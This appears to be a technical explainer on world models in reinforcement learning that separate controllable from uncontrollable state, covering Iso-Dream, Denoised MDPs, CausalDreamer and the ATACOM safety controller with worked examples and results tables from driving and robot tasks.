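The policy chooses its action from e_t. The softmax turns the match between c and each u into weights that sum to 1. If the match scores are 0 for the present, 1 for the next step and 3 for the step after that, the weights are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so the policy's input mostly represents the traffic two steps ahead. If a truck is going to move into the lane by then, the agent can start braking now.

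### Results on a simulated highway

Pan and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the reward that Zhang and colleagues used for DBC. The agent drove for up to 1,000 steps among 30 other vehicles. Over three training runs, Iso-Dream did much better than DreamerV2 and outperformed DBC. The paper plots these results as curves without listing final values.

In one ablation, the policy received c and the current u but no forecast, and its performance dropped significantly, so knowing where the other cars were was not enough for the best result. Because both agents had access to u, the comparison measures the benefit of forecasting, not of keeping u.

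An extended version, Iso-Dream++, allows for a closer comparison. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations*, give approximate returns on the highway after 500,000 steps:

| Method | What the policy receives | Return |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | one undivided state | 10 |
| Denoised MDPs | only the part classed as controllable and reward-relevant | 25 |
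| Iso-Dream++ | the controllable part and a forecast of the uncontrollable part | 60 |

The order suggests that dividing the state helps even when the policy ignores one part, and that using both parts helps more. But the three systems differ in other ways, and the figure for Denoised MDPs comes from a competitor's experiments. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) also describes Denoised MDPs as variable and only moderately successful when distractors are present.

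The forecast can be short. Windows of 5, 10 and 15 steps worked about equally well, while a window of 0 did significantly worse. The reward formula uses 0.05 seconds per step, so five steps would be a quarter of a second.

The contents of the two branches are some of the best evidence against using controllability to decide what to delete. The camera sits on the agent's car, so steering shifts every pixel. After training, the action-conditioned branch mainly modelled mountains and trees, and the action-free branch modelled the other vehicles. An agent that kept only the action-conditioned branch would therefore have lost most of the information about traffic.

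The division also lets us reuse one part of a model. Pan and colleagues trained the action-free branch on daytime traffic, then used it as the starting point for training on night traffic, where the road looks different but other cars move the same way. This helped considerably, while reusing a DreamerV2 model trained on daytime traffic helped only a little.

### Other drivers react

The first Iso-Dream assumes the uncontrollable part evolves on its own, but real drivers brake when someone pulls in front of them. Suppose moving into a gap in the next lane is worth 5 if the driver behind brakes and −20 if not. If the driver brakes 90% of the time when a car pulls in, the move is worth 0.9 · 5 − 0.1 · 20 = 2.5 on average.

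A forecast that ignores the agent's own car can only reflect how often drivers brake in general. If they brake in 10% of recorded steps, changing lanes appears to be worth 0.1 · 5 − 0.9 · 20 = −17.5, so the agent never does it. In dense traffic, where drivers brake most of the time, the same averaging could make the agent expect a driver who hasn't seen it to brake.

Iso-Dream++ handles reactions with a gate between the branches. A small network reads c and u and sets a switch w to 1 if it detects an interaction and to 0 otherwise. The next uncontrollable state then follows

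u_{t+1} ~ p(u_{t+1} | u_t, w_t · c_t)

The agent overtook other cars in heavy traffic when it had the gate but tended to stay behind the vehicle in front without it, as expected from the lane-change example. Pan and colleagues show this with pictures from individual drives and don't count how often each behaviour occurred. The return fell when they removed the gate and another new component together, and they attribute most of the gain on the highway to the gate.

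The gate works only in the first step of each forecast, because the agent's later positions depend on actions it hasn't chosen yet. From the second step on, the other cars move as if the agent had no effect on them. The forecast can therefore include a driver who responds to where the agent's car is now, but not one who would brake three steps into the agent's lane change. Forecasting later reactions would require a separate forecast for every plan, which would remove the efficiency that made the division attractive.

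### When the reward is a sum

Wang and colleagues also divide the state, but their policy uses only one part. In the introduction to their paper on Denoised MDPs, they give the example of a person who wants as much sunlight as possible in a room and should open the curtain whatever the weather. In the body of the paper, they say that an agent can't safely ignore some uncontrollable things, such as traffic lights or, for a sailor, the wind. They let the agent drop only uncontrollable variables whose effect on the reward is additive.

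In the version that Wang and colleagues used for their main experiments, the state has two parts, x and y, with

P(x′, y′ | x, y, a) = P(x′ | x, a) · P(y′ | y)

r = r_x(x) + r_y(y)

No action changes the total of r_y, so the policy can ignore it, as with the unavoidable toll. The condition is stricter than in Dietterich and colleagues' theorem, because it also requires that y not affect x′.

A collision penalty breaks the condition because it depends on the positions of both cars. Suppose there are two lanes and the agent loses 10 whenever it is in the same lane as another car:

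| | Other car on the left | Other car on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent on the left** | −10 | 0 |
| **Agent on the right** | 0 | −10 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the best approximation of the form r_x + r_y is −5 in every cell, which gives no reason to prefer either lane. A policy based only on the agent's own lane loses 5 per step on average, while one that also uses the other car's position can avoid any loss.

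The factorisation allows x to include things the agent does not control, such as the other car, because P(x′ | x, a) doesn't have to depend on the action. A model that fits the rewards in the table exactly has to put both cars in x. x then contains the information the policy needs, although "controllable" is the wrong name for part of it.

Whether training finds this solution depends on the regulariser. Many divisions fit the same data, and in the extreme case x contains everything. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the fit that minimizes I(x; o | a), the information that x contains about the observations o once the actions are known. In practice, they minimize

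L = L_recon + α · (KL_x + β · KL_y)

L_recon measures errors in the reconstructed image and reward. KL_x measures how far x departs from the forward model's forecast once the encoder has seen the current image, so it penalizes new information in x. KL_y does the same for y. The weight β, which multiplies KL_y, is at most 1, and lowering it reduces the penalty for storing information in y. With β = 0.25, the penalty for storing the same information is four times as large in x as in y.

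The other car therefore goes into x only if this improves the reward prediction by more than the extra penalty. In the two-lane example, always predicting −5 has an average squared error of 25. If the cars collided in only one step out of 500, always predicting the average would have an error of just 0.2. Data from careful drivers contain few collisions, so the regulariser could push the other car into y, where the policy can't use it.

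An agent can drop y if the reward is additive, and sometimes even if it isn't. In the sunlight example, the weather multiplies the effect of opening the curtain. If an open curtain is worth 10 on a sunny day and 2 on a cloudy one, and a closed curtain is always worth 0, these values can't be written as a sum of the two parts, but opening the curtain is still best in any weather. If opening it also reduced the reward by 3 because of lost heat, it would be worth 7 on a sunny day and −1 on a cloudy one, and the person would have to look outside first.

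Where the condition holds, dropping y can help a lot. Wang and colleagues averaged returns over three simulated robot tasks:

| Images | Denoised MDPs | TIA | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 801 | 770 | 849 |
| Video background | 598 | 407 | 228 |
| Video background and a sensor that it disturbs | 563 | 261 | 212 |

The agent didn't need to react to any of the distractors in these tests. In one task, Reacher, it does need to track something it can't control, the ball that the arm has to reach. Reward depends on the distance between the arm and the ball, so the ball belongs in x. Wang and colleagues report that their model separated the background cleanly there too. But the ball stays put, so the forward model can predict its position after the first frame, and keeping it in x adds nothing more to the KL_x penalty. Another car would add to the penalty whenever it did something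 the forward model didn't predict.

### Four groups inside a large world model

*CausalDreamer*, from October 2026, applies the division to an existing world model with 350 million parameters, pretrained on 200 tasks. The model's encoder turns each frame into 4,096 numbers. Jha and colleagues froze this encoder and trained four small networks to recode its output into four groups of 1,024 numbers, sorted by controllability and reward relevance. Together, the groups have to reproduce the original 4,096 numbers. They then trained the existing forward model further to predict the four groups.

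The agent plans by simulating sequences of actions and choosing those with the highest predicted reward. A score of 0 means it does no better than random actions, and 1 means it matches an expert. The control had the same further training without the division, but its scores cover only 10 episodes per task instead of 20.

| Tasks | Pretrained model | Control | *CausalDreamer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training tasks | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.199 |
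| of these, Pong | −0.083 | −0.145 | 0.007 |
| Six altered versions of training tasks | 0.246 | not reported | 0.307 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | not reported | −0.055 |

The control scored below the pretrained model, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the improvement on the training tasks is small, and most of it comes from one task, in which a robot finger turns an object. Without that task, the averages would be 0.195 and 0.187. Among the altered tasks, *CausalDreamer* gained on all three with a new background or object and lost on all three with a new maze. Jha and colleagues report no significance tests, and neither model did meaningfully better than random actions in the new environments.

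Pong is the most relevant task here because the agent has to react to a ball that it can influence only by hitting it. Jha and colleagues list Pong among the largest gains, but the agent improved only from slightly worse than random play to about random, so the result is not evidence that the division helps an agent use something it can't control.

The four groups are also less separate than their names imply. Only the controllable groups receive the action, but all four receive the whole frame, which already shows what the action did. When the forward model predicts the next state, every group has access to the action. The part of the forward model that predicts reward for the planner also uses all four groups, so reward-irrelevant information can still affect a plan.

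Jha and colleagues tested whether the background stays out of the reward-relevant groups. They rendered the same episodes with two different backgrounds and measured where the representation changed. In the two tasks they examined, 21% and 26% of the change fell into the reward-relevant groups, compared with more than half in the corresponding parts of the original encoder's output. They did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions, or whether information needed for the reward stays in the groups meant for it.

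### A moving person in a safety rule

Robot engineers sometimes specify the division by hand. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, do so in ATACOM, a method that lets a robot learn while it obeys a safety rule. The rule takes the form k(c, u) ≤ 0, where c is the robot's state and u is the state of bodies that it can't directly control. To keep a distance of at least η from a person, for example, one can set

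k(c, u) = η − ‖c − u‖

The value of k changes when either of them moves:

dk/dt = (∂k/∂c) · dc/dt + (∂k/∂u) · du/dt

The robot's actions affect only the first term. The second is a drift term, which the controller has to compensate for by moving the robot. Suppose a person is 2 metres away and walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, and the minimum distance is 0.5 metres. Then k is −1.5 and rises by 1 per second. If the robot stands still, it breaks the rule after 1.5 seconds. A controller that leaves out the drift term would treat standing still as safe.

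To enforce the rule, ATACOM adds a variable μ that measures the remaining margin, so that k + μ = 0. It then converts the policy's action into a motion that maintains this equation, including a correction for drift. If the person is walking away, the controller can skip this correction, which would otherwise make the robot follow them.

ATACOM needs the person's velocity and a model of the robot, but not a model of the person. Liu and colleagues tested how much knowing velocity matters with a simulated robot that headed for a target among ten moving obstacles, each circling its starting point. The table shows the share of 1,000 episodes in which the robot arrived in time without a collision.

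| Obstacles' top speed, compared with the robot's | Exact velocity | Velocity estimated from noisy positions | Velocity assumed to be zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 150% | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The controller knew where the obstacles were in every case, so the last column shows the effect of ignoring their motion. As on Iso-Dream's highway, the current positions were not enough. Even with exact velocities, the controller still failed sometimes, because some obstacles were faster than the robot and sometimes several closed in at once and left it no safe way out.

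These results come from a hand-written policy and from obstacles the designer had already identified. They show why an agent should use the uncontrollable part, but they don't help it find that part in a camera image.

### Whether training can find the division

Prediction alone doesn't determine how to divide a state. Putting a variable that actions change into an action-free branch makes the forecasts worse. But a variable such as a traffic light, which no action changes, can go in either branch, because the action-conditioned branch can learn to ignore the action.

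Pan and colleagues found that the division in the first Iso-Dream varied between training runs, and sometimes the action-conditioned branch modeled almost everything that moved. Iso-Dream++ counters this by feeding both branches made-up actions during training. The action-conditioned branch receives an action and its opposite, and training rewards variance between its two predictions. For example, if it predicts position −1 for steering left and +1 for steering right, the variance is 2. The action-free branch also receives different actions, but training penalizes any variance in its predictions. Over ten runs per task, this improved results in most of the robot tasks with video backgrounds.

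Liu, Huang and colleagues use the same four groups as *CausalDreamer* and, as Jha and colleagues note, prove that the groups are identifiable in blocks. This means that, under the proof's assumptions, training can recover each group as a whole but not the individual variables within it. The guarantee doesn't carry over to *CausalDreamer*, which doesn't use the training objective behind the proof.

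An imperfect division does less harm if the policy receives both parts. A traffic light placed in the wrong branch still reaches the policy, whereas an agent that discards one branch may lose the light. The mistake still causes a problem in Iso-Dream, because the agent can't predict the light's future states without first choosing its own actions.

### Billboards in the uncontrollable part

A separate branch for uncontrollable things also collects useless ones. Iso-Dream's action-free branch helps reconstruct the image, so training encourages it to keep anything that moves. In the robot tasks, it captured sea waves and fires from the background videos.

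Pan and colleagues deal with this by choosing for each task whether the policy should use the uncontrollable part. They switch it off for robots in front of video backgrounds and on for driving, and acknowledge that this choice relies on prior knowledge of the environment. On a real street, the uncontrollable part would contain both a truck and a flickering billboard. The attention mechanism can't separate the truck from the billboard either, because it assigns one weight to each future moment as a whole.

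One possible criterion is whether an uncontrollable variable changes what the agent can do. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) distinguishes uncontrollable features that affect the controllable part from those that don't. It trains an agent to reach as many distinguishable future states as possible. Reacting to features that don't affect the controllable part can't increase that number, so under the paper's assumptions the agent's internal state ignores them. This criterion would keep an obstacle or ice on the road but drop a traffic light that affects only whether the agent is fined.

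Reward provides another criterion for deciding which uncontrollable variables to keep. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) combines reward prediction with an objective that recovers the controllable part. It treats an uncontrollable variable as a distractor only if the variable affects neither the reward nor the future of the controllable part. The traffic light is therefore kept if the training reward includes the fine. However, a neon sign that usually matches the light in the training data may be kept too.

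In ATACOM, the designer selects what the controller must react to by writing the safety rule. A billboard never enters the calculation because no rule mentions it. But if the designer writes a rule for pedestrians and forgets cyclists, the controller will not compensate for a cyclist's motion either.
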